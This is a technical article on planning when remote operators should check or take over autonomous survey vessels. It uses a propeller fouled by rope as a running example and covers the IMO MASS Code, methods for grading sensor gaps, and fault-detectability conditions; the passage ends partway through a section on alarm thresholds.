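# Planning human takeover of autonomous vessels around what their sensors cannot detect

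## Autonomous vessels, their remote operators and the problem of undetected faults

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose software steers, sets speed or runs machinery for at least part of a voyage without a person deciding each action. Many have nobody aboard, so a person ashore watches the readings the vessel transmits and takes control when something goes wrong. But some faults and hazards never appear in the readings, or appear only as a small change that could have several harmless causes. Operators can still plan for these problems by settling before departure when a person will check, decide or take over.

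The standard example of an undetected fault is a rope round the propeller. An unmanned survey boat a few metres long might be running parallel lines over the seabed, measuring depth with sonar, when drifting rope winds round its propeller. The boat slows from four knots to about three and a half, and motor current and temperature rise a little but stay under their alarm limits. No sensor aboard detects rope, and a headwind or a foul tide would slow the boat just as much. The operator ashore sees a boat on its line, running slightly late. Nothing alerts the operator until the rope tightens and the motor stops, perhaps with rocks downwind.

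### Entanglement and marine growth

A propeller's angled blades turn on a shaft and push water astern, which pushes the vessel ahead. To produce good thrust, the blades need clean flow over them and enough torque (turning force) from the motor to keep them moving. Seafarers call a propeller "fouled" when something disrupts the flow or drags on the blades, and they use the word for two different conditions.

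Entanglement happens suddenly, when rope, net, weed or debris catches on the propeller blades or winds onto the shaft. *Fouled by Fishing Net*, published by the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes a twin-engined boat on passage from Breskens to Burnham-on-Crouch. After a loud bang, the starboard engine dropped from 2,300 to 1,700 revolutions per minute. Those aboard checked the engine and transmission thoroughly before concluding that the propeller was fouled. With the port engine slowed to match, the boat still made 8 knots. When it came out of the water the next day, a 1.5-metre ball of fishing net was on the propeller and had snapped part of the rope cutter. One voluntary report is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how well a boat can run with a badly fouled propeller.

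IMCA's *Fishing nets caught in propellers*, an incident notice from a marine contractors' association, describes a vessel that was preparing to resume survey work at night, a little over one nautical mile from shore, when it caught unmarked nets in both main propellers. A second propeller is the usual backup if the first fails, but here the same hazard affected both. Rope used in a vessel's own operations can also foul a propeller. IMCA's *Rope on propeller causing partial loss of propulsion* (2018) describes a platform supply vessel whose port engine shut down after the port propeller picked up a mooring rope 20 centimetres thick, following a misunderstanding between the crane operator and the deck crew.

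A British accident investigation, *Immobilisation and flooding of dredger Shearwater* (2021), describes how the dredger's own towline fouled its propeller shafts near Kinlochbervie, Scotland, in April 2020, leaving it unable to move. The unmanned barge it was towing then hit it repeatedly and holed it, causing flooding. It took a lifeboat, a workboat and an emergency towing vessel to stabilise the situation. After an uncrewed survey vessel capsized in a separate incident, CHIRP warned that a disabled craft adrift is a hazard to navigation, and that its moving parts and live electrical systems can endanger anyone, including rescuers, who approaches without knowing its design.

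Marine growth such as slime, weed and barnacles roughens the propeller blades over weeks or months. The motor gradually needs more power for the same speed, without a sharp change on any single voyage. A battery-powered boat loses range and some of the spare thrust it would need to get clear of a strong tide. Growth also shifts what counts as a normal reading, which makes a light entanglement harder to distinguish from the effect of a dirty propeller. A rope may require stopping the motor at once, whereas growth can be cleaned off at the next convenient date.

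### What the crew used to notice

People aboard notice a fouled propeller in ways that no equipment list records. They feel vibration through the deck, hear the engine's pitch change, and may smell hot rubber or oil. If they are unsure, someone looks over the stern for a trailing line or an uneven wash. In the North Sea case above, an ordinary engine-speed sensor would have recorded the drop to 1,700 revolutions but not the bang, and it was people who then ruled out the engine as the cause.

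Removing the crew removes all of this, and shipping rules gave designers little reason to record it beforehand. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, acknowledges in the preamble to its 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* that it wrote its earlier regulatory instruments on the assumption that at least a minimum crew would be aboard to carry out the ship's tasks. Those tasks included noticing things, whether or not anyone had listed this as a duty.

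Accident statistics leave out most of the accidents that crews prevent, because a deckhand who spots a rope and has the engine stopped in time usually produces no accident report. Advocates of autonomous ships often cite the claim that human error causes 70 to 80 per cent of accidents, and expect accidents to fall by as much without crews. Writing for the Dutch research organisation TNO in *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, van den Broek (2019) rejected this inference because nobody knows how often crews have turned a near-disaster into a safe situation.

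### In the loop and on the loop

A remote operator is a qualified person who takes over the crew's work from a remote operations centre, a place away from the vessel where people can run some or all of its functions. Few in the industry now expect the operator to disappear. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which sets technical standards for ships, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

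A human is "in the loop" when the software needs that person's decision before it can act, such as accepting or refusing a proposed change of course. A human is "on the loop" when the software acts by itself while the person supervises and may intervene. Neither position solves the rope problem. An operator in the loop responds only to the software's prompts, which don't cover whether the propeller is clear unless a designer included that check. An operator on the loop sees no reason to intervene because every reading on the display is within limits.

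Van den Broek distinguishes a full-time supervisor from a part-time one, who does other work until the system alerts them, and from an intervener, who steps in only on the rare occasions when a nearly independent system fails. He expects one operator to look after several ships but thinks constantly cycling between them is not feasible, so something must direct the operator's attention. He suggests anomalies in the ship's behaviour, a message from the ship that one of its sensors is working badly, or a preset point in the voyage, such as the approach to a harbour. The preset point is the most useful of these for a fault that no sensor reports, because it is chosen in advance and, unlike the other two, requires no signal from the vessel.

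### Terms from the MASS Code

IMO's definitions give planners shared terms for what happens between the first turn of rope and a stopped boat. The table paraphrases six of them and applies each to the survey boat. These applications are illustrations and do not come from the Code.

| Term | Meaning | On the survey boat |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition that can make an item fail | Rope round the propeller |
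| Failure | An item loses the ability to perform its specified function | The motor stalls and thrust is gone |
| Operational design domain | The range of internal and external conditions in which one system can work as intended | The currents and available thrust with which the autopilot can hold a survey line |
| Operational envelope | The description of the whole vessel's capabilities and limitations | Permitted area, weather, traffic and radio coverage |
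| Degraded state | A departure from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state | The autopilot can no longer hold the line, but the boat can still travel safely |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for a vessel that cannot stay within its envelope | The boat lies at anchor |

Because the design domain applies to one system and the envelope to the whole vessel, a system can leave its domain while the vessel remains within its envelope. IMO treats this as a degraded state. The worse case is an "unsafe state", in which faults or excessive demands have carried a system outside the envelope and it has not entered a fallback state. An undetected rope can put a boat in this state by taking away spare thrust that the software's plan still relies on.

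The choice of fallback also matters. Van den Broek imagines a last-resort "safe mode" in which the ship slows and holds position, either by dynamic positioning (computer-controlled thrust) or by lowering an anchor. If a rope is wrapped around a boat's only propeller, only the anchor is of much use.

### Status, timetable and scope of the Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, a mandatory version is planned for adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The 2032 date is uncertain. *IMO MSC 111*, by the classification society DNV, describes it as the earliest possible. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations thought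 the timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Before then, IMO wants an "experience-building phase" in which it collects evidence from ships that apply the voluntary Code. The working group ran out of time in May to discuss how the phase should run, so IMO invited proposals for the next session, along with draft instructions for a reporting template and a data repository. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) gives the dates of that session. Until the committee makes its decisions, it will be unclear whether operators must report faults that their sensors missed.

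The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, where the flag state finds other rules impracticable or insufficient for their autonomous or remote functions. In practice, these are larger ships on international voyages. The Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries, cargo high-speed craft and government ships on purely non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous vessels below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The survey boat in the example is far too small to come under the Code except through that invitation, and it would be excluded if a government ran it for its own non-commercial surveys.

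Small survey craft therefore depend mainly on national rules. In the United Kingdom, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency covers them in the third edition of its Workboat Code, which has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. Commenting on a near miss with an uncrewed vessel in a busy port, CHIRP explains that the operating company must formally nominate a master and a remote operator, both usually ashore. One person may hold both roles on a small vessel, but a remote operator may control only one vessel at a time. This limit is much stricter than the several ships per operator that van den Broek expects, though he is thinking more of supervision than of direct control. CHIRP also reports that training and certification standards are struggling to keep pace with the technology.

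The 24 chapters of IMO's adopted Code for autonomous ships use modes of operation, which specify whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are aboard. They contain no scale of autonomy, although press accounts often present one. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range from automation with a crew aboard, through remote control with or without a crew, to full autonomy, which closely resembles the four "degrees of autonomy" that IMO used in an earlier review of its rules. The lowest level fits the Code especially badly, since IMO states in the preamble that enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship.

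A mode can change between phases of a voyage. For example, a boat may leave harbour with two people aboard, drop them at the breakwater and continue alone. A planner can mark on the chart the point after which nobody aboard can watch or listen. A single autonomy grade for the whole boat would not show that point.

### Known and unknown gaps

An information gap is something that people or software need to know for a task but that the vessel's sensors do not report reliably, in time, or at all. Some gaps are unmeasurable faults in the vessel itself, such as a rope round the propeller. No installed sensor measures these faults directly, although someone may be able to infer them from other readings. Other gaps are blind spots in the vessel's surroundings, such as a floating net that neither the radar nor the cameras detect. The net becomes a fault if the boat runs over it.

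A gap is known if somebody identified it before the voyage. Planners can provide only general protection against unknown gaps, such as spare thrust and extra distance from rocks. They can also read incident reports, which may help them identify some of these gaps in advance. Planners can do much more about known gaps and have less excuse for failing to act on them.

Suppose the survey company accepts that no sensor on its boat will report a rope. It could fit another sensor, infer the propeller's condition from motor current and speed, keep the boat away from fishing grounds, or have the operator run a check at fixed points. It could also accept the risk on some stretches of the voyage. Constant checking ties up an operator and cancels much of the saving from an uncrewed boat, but if nobody checks, the first warning is the failure itself. The company needs a written rule between these extremes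 that sets out what the plan requires, and when, for a problem it already knows no sensor will report. Fault diagnosis, risk analysis, human factors research and maritime regulation each supply part of an answer, but no published method appears to combine them into one procedure.

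## How to list what a vessel's sensors cover and miss

Before a company can write a rule for the problems its sensors miss, it must identify those problems. It works better to start from the voyage than from the equipment list, which shows only what the vessel has. The company can work out what somebody has to know at each point in the voyage, then look for a sensor that supplies that information. Risk analysts and regulators already publish ways to break a voyage down. Grading how well the sensors supply each piece of information is an inference from their methods, and the choice of grades is open to argument.

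### From a voyage to a list of questions

The European Maritime Safety Agency's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method for judging whether an autonomous ship is at least as safe as a conventional one, includes a ready-made way to break down a mission. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides a mission into phases, then operations, then control functions and finally control actions. Its example runs from carrying cargo between two ports, through arrival and docking, down to "adjust speed". A new phase usually begins when the surroundings change or when an operation starts or ends. The survey boat's phases might be leaving harbour, the passage out, the survey lines, the passage home and recovery. The splitting stops once a single agent, human or software, is responsible for each action.

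Kvinnesland and colleagues warn analysts not to list only the functions that directly control something, because monitoring and auxiliary functions matter too. Checking that the propeller is clear is one such monitoring task, and it's easy to leave out because crews did it without anyone giving it a name.

The MASS Code supplies the next division. IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. Any one of these is enough, so looking over the stern counts as a control action even if nothing comes of it. For "adjust speed" on a survey line, the four parts need different things:

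- To acquire information, the software needs the boat's speed and the motor's revolutions and current.
- To analyse it, the software needs to know what speed that much power normally gives in this wind and tide.
- To decide, it needs to know how much room there is downwind if the motor stops.
- To act, it needs confirmation that the motor obeyed.

A planner who thought only about acquiring information would write down the sensors the boat already has and miss most of the rest.

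The planner should write each need as a specific question and note how late an answer would still be useful. "Is there rope round the propeller?" is better than "propulsion status", because a motor controller can correctly report a normal status with rope on the shaft. Beside the question, the planner names the sensor, what it physically measures, and whether the reading reaches the shore or stays in a log aboard. The physical quantity matters because, for example, a GPS receiver measures speed over the ground, while a propeller drives the boat through the water. A boat making four knots through the water shows two knots on GPS against a two-knot tide and six with the tide behind it.

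### Five grades of coverage

The planner can then grade the answer to each question:

- Measured: an installed sensor reports the thing itself, in time, in the conditions expected.
- Inferred: software or a person works it out from readings of something else.
- Late: the answer comes, but after the task needed it.
- Aboard only: a person on the boat could tell, but nobody ashore can.
- Unavailable: nobody can tell, aboard or ashore.

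Anything below "measured" is an information gap. An inference may narrow the gap a good deal, though only tests can show how far.

Planners grade each question separately for each phase of the voyage. A forward camera may justify "measured" for nearby boats at noon and "unavailable" in fog. If two people ride the survey boat as far as the breakwater, they can answer every "aboard only" question until they step off, and none after that. A planner unsure between two grades should enter the worse one, because a question mistakenly graded "measured" is left out of all later planning.

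### Why an answer is missing

The grade shows how bad a gap is. The cause suggests what to do about it, and most gaps have one of seven causes:

- No sensor. Nothing aboard responds to the condition, so the company must fit something or send someone to look.
- Wrong quantity measured. A sensor works perfectly but measures a neighbour of the thing the task needs, as GPS does for speed through the water.
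- Limited range or field of view. The survey sonar points down, so it gives no depth ahead of the boat.
- Dependence on weather. Spray, fog or darkness takes away an answer that was there an hour before.
- Ambiguity between causes. The reading changes, but several explanations fit. A second sensor of the same type won't help, whereas a different measurement or a deliberate test manoeuvre might.
- Delay. Slow sensors, slow processing or a slow radio link use up the time in which somebody could have acted.
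- Loss of the data link. The sensor works and the answer stays on the boat.

Unlike the other causes, a broken link simultaneously downgrades every answer the operator relies on, so it makes sense to grade the whole list twice, once with the link up and once with it down.

The table applies the procedure to the survey boat, assuming it has GPS, a forward camera, a downward sonar, a radio link, and sensors for motor current, temperature and revolutions. The entries are illustrative.

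| What the task needs to know | Nearest source | Grade | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there rope round the propeller? | Motor current and boat speed | Inferred, weakly | No sensor; wind and tide produce the same signs |
| Has marine growth roughened the propeller? | Power needed for a given speed, compared over weeks | Late | Ambiguity and delay |
| How fast is the boat moving through the water? | GPS speed and a tidal forecast | Inferred | Wrong quantity measured |
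| Is a net floating ahead? | Forward camera | Unavailable at night or in rough water | Weather and limited range |
| Is a line trailing astern? | A person looking over the stern | Aboard only | Field of view |
| How deep is the water ahead? | Sonar, once the boat is over the spot | Late | Field of view |
| Did the motor stop when ordered? | Revolutions sent over the link | Late on a slow link | Delay |
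| What is the boat doing while the link is down? | Log aboard, read afterwards | Late | Loss of the data link |

If a planner fills the depth row from a chart, that entry also needs a grade, because charted depths can be wrong. In 2015 the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) held a workshop with field trials near Solomons, Maryland. According to ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, virtually all the charted depths in the trial area came from a wartime survey made with sounding poles. The chart showed as little as one foot of water in most of the shoal areas, where the new measurements mostly found a metre or more. The chart happened to err on the safe side, by understating the depth.

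### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team writing questions from its own experience will forget some. Several established methods prompt people to look where they otherwise wouldn't, each in a different way.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system item by item. For each item the team writes down its function, the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects. In a common version the team also rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to notice. It multiplies the three into a priority number. Rope on the survey boat's propeller might produce this row, with invented ratings:

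| Item and function | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Present detection | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller turns shaft power into thrust | Too little thrust for the power, because of rope | Boat slows, motor overheats, propulsion fails | Temperature alarm, usually late | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

The detection rating is the one that reveals information gaps, but multiplying it by the severity and occurrence ratings can hide them. A cooling inlet that clogs often but sets off a prompt alarm might score 8 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which also gives 216. The two faults need quite different plans. Anyone using FMEA to list gaps should sort by the detection rating alone, highest first. The team must also agree that the rating refers to detection at sea, because manufacturers often use it to rate how well their tests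 catch faults before a product ships.

A deeper weakness of FMEA is that it can miss failures in which nothing breaks, such as rope wrapped around a propeller. A team that asks how the propeller could break will think of a lost blade or a sheared shaft. It is likely to think of rope only if it asks how the propeller could stop producing thrust.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when every component works. The team draws a diagram of who commands what and which readings come back. On the survey boat, the operator commands the autopilot and the autopilot commands the motor. Each controller acts on a "process model", its current picture of the thing it controls. For every command, the team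 asks whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. The team then looks for possible causes of each harmful case, such as a wrong process model or missing feedback.

For propulsion, a row might begin with the autopilot ordering more thrust to get back to four knots. This is the right response to a headwind, but it is unsafe with rope round the propeller because the extra turns may wind the rope tighter and overheat the motor. The autopilot gives the order because its process model treats the propeller as clear, and nothing on the boat reports the propeller's condition to correct the model.

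FMEA could easily miss this result, because the harm comes from software that is working as designed. The diagram also shows that the operator ashore relies on the same readings as the software, so the operator's picture of the boat contains the same mistake. Adding a supervisor who watches the same screen doesn't supply the missing feedback.

### Interdependence analysis

Coactive design is an approach to building robots that work with people as teammates. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2014) describes three requirements. Each side must be able to observe what it needs to know about the other (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence it (directability). Interdependence analysis applies these ideas to a task by setting out what the human and the robot need from each other.

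*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses it on a humanoid robot that approaches and opens doors. The analysis colours each part of the task. Green parts generally work well, and yellow parts are less than fully reliable or capable. Orange means that a part isn't good enough and other parts suffer for it, while red means that the function is missing or never works. Arrows show which parts depend on which. An adapted row for the survey boat could look like this:

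| Part of the task | Boat's software | Operator ashore | Crew aboard, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing rope on the propeller | Red: no sensor for it | Orange: can see the boat slow but not why | Yellow: feels vibration and can look astern |

The last column, which is not in the published example, is worth adding because it records what the boat lost when the crew left. It is yellow because crews also get this wrong or take time over it, as happened in the North Sea case.

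The colours describe reliability and capability but not timing. An answer that is always correct but always five minutes late could be rated green, so a planner who uses this method still needs the "late" grade.

### RBAT

EMSA had DNV develop RBAT between August 2020 and December 2024 to help European administrations analyse and approve preliminary designs. Analysts apply guidewords such as "not provided", "too much/too little" and "stops too soon" to one control action at a time. The guidewords closely resemble STPA's questions about commands. Here is the propulsion example from Kvinnesland and colleagues beside an adaptation for the survey boat.

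| Entry | Published example | Survey boat with rope |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | Adjust speed | Adjust speed |
| Guideword | Not provided | Too little |
| Unsafe condition | Vessel fails to reduce speed | Boat produces less thrust than the software ordered |
| Cause | Random hardware, systematic or systemic failure | Systematic failure: the design cannot cope with floating rope |
| Operation and hazard | Harbour manoeuvring near an onshore structure | Survey line upwind of rocks |
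| Operational restriction | Speed below 5 knots | Minimum distance from the rocks |
| Worst outcome | Impact with the dock | Grounding |

The cause a team enters affects the remedy it chooses. In RBAT, the usual remedy for a random hardware failure is redundancy, meaning a spare that takes over. Kvinnesland and colleagues place a system's inability to handle outside hazards under systematic and systemic failures, for which they expect independent safeguards. A team that classifies rope as a hardware failure may therefore rely on a second propeller, which might not solve the problem. The vessel in the previous section caught nets in both main propellers at once.

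RBAT deals with missing information more directly than the other methods. It calls a failure "unannunciated" if it is hidden, or if its signs reach the operator incomplete, misleading or late. A safeguard earns credit only if it can work without an alarm from the failed system. That leaves three ways to detect the problem: analysing the data that the system sends, comparing data from separate systems, or independently observing the result. For rope, observing the result means noticing that the boat moves too slowly for its power. Software or a person can do this, but RBAT requires the person to be supervising actively rather than waiting for an alarm.

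Plans often contain several safeguards that all depend on one observation. For example, the operator might plan to stop the motor, drop the anchor if that fails, and then call for a tow. If the operator learns of the rope only by seeing the boat slow down, RBAT credits these three steps as one safeguard, because Kvinnesland and colleagues cap the number of creditable safeguards at the number of independent ways to detect the problem. On their scale, one sound safeguard gives only "moderate" effectiveness when the boat's propulsion system has no built-in fault handling.

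The method uses the share of operating time that the vessel spends near the relevant hazard, not how often rope fouls propellers. A share under 1 per cent counts as low and one over 10 per cent as high. EMSA presents the absence of probability estimates as a strength. It probably is one for a hazard known mainly through voluntary incident reports, but without such estimates the result can't show whether a check every ten minutes is excessive.

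### Choosing among the methods

Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, reviewed existing risk-assessment methods to see whether they suit autonomous ships. When she began in 2017, few published methods dealt with these ships, and fewer still considered hazards from people interacting with automation. She concluded that there was too little operating data for accurate numerical risk estimates, and argued for involving operators in the assessment while the design can still change. Hoem later helped write RBAT, so the two works aren't independent support for leaving probabilities out.

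Her review assessed which methods are suitable but did not compare how many gaps each would find on the same boat, so the choice has to rest on how the methods work. IMO's MASS Code refers designers to STPA and RBAT, among other guidance, but prescribes neither.

A full RBAT study of every function would be disproportionate for a small survey company. Eight guidewords and six categories of cause give 48 combinations per function. Kvinnesland and colleagues explain how to merge or dismiss most of them, but the work still adds up across functions. The company could reduce the work by using STPA to identify each controller's model of the situation and what would correct it, then applying RBAT's cap on safeguards to the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

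### The 2015 scale of vessel self-awareness

Participants at ACT's 2015 workshop wanted common terms for how much a vessel can do and how closely people must watch it. Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire wrote the resulting proposal for five levels of autonomy. The lower four each cover operations, survey sensors and the vessel's ability to monitor its own state, which ACT calls "self-awareness".

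At level 1, the boat sends basic readings for display. At level 2, it also logs them and raises alarms when they reach fixed limits. Level 3 adds models of the boat's performance, such as its turning radius or fuel consumption. At level 4, the boat checks whether it responds to its own commands as expected. ACT, for example, checks whether more thrust produces more speed. At level 5, self-awareness becomes part of the boat's general planning.

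The survey boat in the running example is at level 2. Its motor current stays under a fixed limit, so no alarm sounds. ACT warned in its report that a vessel without a model of its own expected behaviour cannot alert its operators, who must "hope that nothing unexpected occurs", when its propulsion is fouled, when it snags fishing gear, or when its navigation system switches from measuring positions to estimating them. A level 4 boat would detect the mismatch between thrust and speed, but it couldn't determine whether rope or a headwind was responsible. Moving up the scale therefore narrows the gap only from "unavailable" to "inferred".

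ACT paired the scale with three levels of supervision:

- Attended: someone watches continuously, ready to act. This requires constant telemetry.
- Monitored: the operator does other work, checks the vessel at regular intervals and relies partly on its alarms.
- Independent: people review the vessel's status from time to time and rely largely on alarms. They may be unable to steer it remotely or reach it in time.

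The report uses a 20-foot survey vessel as an example. With level 1 self-awareness, it would probably need attended operation ten nautical miles offshore in light traffic. With level 2 alarms, an organisation willing to accept considerably more risk could use monitored operation. A vessel with level 4 abilities throughout might run independently off Alaska, but ACT doubted that most operators would accept this in New York Harbor. These examples come from a workshop discussion, and no trial data supports the boundaries between them.

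Hydrographic surveyors later adopted a shortened version of the scale, including its supervision levels, in their operating guidance. IMO uses no levels, but it expects an autonomous or remotely operated system to detect whether its current state is within its operational design domain. This resembles self-awareness applied to one system at a time. But if the domain for the boat's autopilot assumes a clear propeller, the autopilot cannot detect that a fouled propeller has taken it outside that domain. A designer would find this problem in the gap list.

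RBAT replaces ACT's supervision levels with active human supervision, passive human supervision and supervision by software. Active supervision is close to ACT's "attended" level. In passive supervision, a person responds when the system signals that it needs help, but doesn't make the regular checks included in ACT's "monitored" level. Those checks can help catch faults that raise no alarm, so people planning for fouled propellers have reason to keep the "monitored" level.

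### Gaps that nobody thought of

A sceptic can object that the most dangerous gaps are the ones missing from the list. The people who wrote it share the same training and understanding of the boat, and a reviewer can't see a blank where a row is missing. A table with every cell graded may even do harm if a manager takes it as proof that the company has dealt with what the sensors can't see, and has the operator pay less attention. This worry is more than theoretical, because Hoem complains that risk assessment too often serves as assurance after the design is finished.

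The objection is right that a list can include only the gaps someone has thought of, but that is a weaker reason not to make one, because a company without a list has the same unknown gaps and hasn't written down the known ones. One way to limit the false comfort is to observe the result independently, as RBAT emphasizes, because this doesn't require anyone to have imagined the cause. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of an emergency shutdown system, which uses its own sensors to monitor the process and stops it when a critical value goes out of range, whatever the reason. On the survey boat, a check of speed against power would respond to rope, and also to a plastic bag or a bent blade that no one had listed. This kind of check can't help with a hazard that changes no reading until it is too late.

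A company can also estimate how many gaps its list leaves out. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking a sample, then counting the marked animals in a second sample. Software inspectors have adapted this technique to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. Suppose engineers list 18 gaps on the survey boat, experienced boat crew separately list 15, and nine appear on both lists. The estimated total is 18 × 15 ÷ 9, or 30. The combined list has 24 entries, which suggests that both groups missed about six gaps.

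The calculation assumes that the groups worked independently and that every gap was equally easy to find. But both groups are likely to miss an obscure gap, so the true number is probably higher than six. Using the technique on a vessel's information gaps is an untested suggestion, but it estimates how many rows are missing, which makes the list harder to mistake for a complete one.

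## Detecting a fouled propeller from indirect measurements

No sensor on the survey boat detects rope directly, so software or a person has to infer the propeller's condition from indirect measurements such as motor current or speed. But wind and tide also change these readings. Fault diagnosis, a branch of control engineering, has an exact test for whether a set of sensors can distinguish a fault from ordinary disturbances. The survey boat's sensors fail this test on a steady course, though in theory an extra sensor or a deliberate manoeuvre would allow the boat to pass.

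### When a fault is detectable

Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, writes a system's measurements as the sum of four effects:

y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f + G_w w

Here y is the list of measurements, u the commands, d the disturbances, f the faults and w the noise. Each G is a matrix, and each of its columns gives the effect of one input on every measurement. On the survey boat, u includes the ordered shaft speed, d includes wind and tidal current, and f includes rope on the propeller. The software has values only for y and u. Because the equation is linear, it describes a boat well only for small changes around a steady speed.

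Since the software knows the commands, it can use a model to predict their effects and subtract them from the sensor measurements. The difference, called the residual, should stay near zero on a healthy boat and move away from zero when a fault occurs. Disturbances are harder to subtract because nobody knows their size, so the software has to combine the measurements in a way that cancels the disturbances but preserves the effect of the fault.

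Varga gives the condition under which this is possible if there is no noise:

rank [G_d G_fj] > rank G_d

G_fj is the column for fault j, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns among its columns. A fault is detectable only if it changes the measurements in a way that no combination of disturbances could. If some mixture of wind and current would produce exactly the same readings as a rope around the propeller, even better software can't tell them apart from those readings.

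Telling faults apart, which engineers call isolation, is harder. If any number of faults may occur together, Varga's condition is:

rank [G_d G_f] = rank G_d + m_f

Here m_f is the number of faults. Each fault must add a pattern that neither the disturbances nor the other faults can produce. The matrix has one row per measurement, and its rank can't exceed its number of rows. A boat with three sensors and two independent disturbances can therefore isolate at most one fault.

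Designers who lack enough sensors often assume that only one fault occurs at a time. They build several residuals, each sensitive to some faults and not others, then check which ones react and compare that pattern to the stored signature of each fault. To build each residual, they treat the faults it should ignore as extra disturbances, which turns fault isolation into a series of detection problems. Varga also recommends this approach in a shorter paper, *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019).

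### A boat that slows by half a knot

Two standard equations give a propeller's thrust T and the torque Q needed to turn it:

T = ρn²D⁴K_T

Q = ρn²D⁵K_Q

Here ρ is the density of the water, n is the shaft speed in revolutions per second, and D is the propeller's diameter. The coefficients K_T and K_Q depend on the propeller's shape and on the ratio J = V/(nD), where V is the speed at which water reaches the propeller. If a headwind slows the boat while the shaft speed stays fixed, J falls and both coefficients rise, so a healthy propeller needs more torque.

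Rope caught in a propeller disrupts the flow over the blades, which lowers the thrust coefficient K_T, and its drag usually raises the torque coefficient K_Q. Marine growth on the blades has a similar effect.

Suppose a boat with a 25-centimetre propeller, turning at a fixed 15 revolutions a second, slows from 5 to 4.5 knots over the ground. The table shows what three sensors would read under different explanations for the slowdown. The table assumes that K_T = 0.45 − 0.4J and K_Q = 0.065 − 0.05J, and that the hull doesn't slow the water reaching the propeller. These coefficients and the torque for the rope are invented.

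| Explanation | GPS speed (knots) | Speed through the water (knots) | Shaft torque (newton metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, before the change | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Head current of half a knot | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Headwind | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Growth on the hull | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Broken propeller blade | 4.5 | 4.5 | Below 7.7 |
| Growth on the propeller | 4.5 | 4.5 | Above 7.7 |
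| Rope on the propeller | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 |

GPS alone can't identify the cause, since it would show 4.5 knots under every explanation. A speed log, which measures speed through the water, can show whether the current is responsible. If the log still reads 5 knots, the propeller is driving the boat as well as before and the current accounts for the loss. If it reads 4.5, the cause could still be wind, hull growth or a problem with the propeller.

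Torque narrows down the cause further only if the software compares it with the right value. A healthy propeller needs 7.7 newton metres at 4.5 knots, so an alarm based on the old figure of 6.9 would sound in every headwind. A reading close to 7.7 suggests extra resistance on the boat, such as wind or hull growth. A higher reading suggests a propeller problem, and a lower one suggests a broken blade, which moves less water.

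The rank condition gives the same answers. The head current changes GPS speed, log speed and torque by (−0.5, 0, 0), the headwind by (−0.5, −0.5, +0.8) and the rope by (−0.5, −0.5, +1.7). With only GPS and the log, wind and current already give a rank of two, the maximum for two measurements, so including the rope does not raise the rank and the rope cannot be detected. Adding torque raises the rank to three and makes the rope detectable.

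The survey boat in the running example has GPS and a motor current reading but no log, and those two readings aren't enough to identify a fouled propeller. A headwind that took 1.1 knots off the boat's speed through the water, combined with a following current of 0.6 knots, would produce the same GPS speed and torque as the rope. A log and a torque reading would be enough even without GPS. But the condition is strict because it allows disturbances of any size. On a calm day with little tide, an operator could reasonably dismiss that combination of wind and current and suspect the propeller.

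If the designer lists growth on the propeller as another fault, even all three sensors can't isolate the rope, because isolation requires a rank of four and the boat has only three measurements. The software can report that something is wrong with the propeller but not what. Timing helps distinguish the two faults, since rope fouls a propeller in seconds and growth takes weeks.

Motor current is also an imperfect substitute for torque. In many electric motors it is roughly proportional to torque, but it includes friction from bearings, seals and gears, so a worn bearing can raise the current just as rope around the propeller would. The motor must also have enough spare torque to hold its shaft speed, or the revolutions fall, as they did on the starboard engine in the North Sea case. A net could cover the blades so that the reduced load from the water offsets the added friction. The torque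 would then look normal for the boat's speed even though the propeller was producing about 30 per cent less thrust than it should.

### Thresholds, false alarms and delay

Waves, sensor noise and model errors can make the residual nonzero even when there is no fault, so the software raises an alarm only when the residual's size passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software detects more faults but also raises more false alarms.

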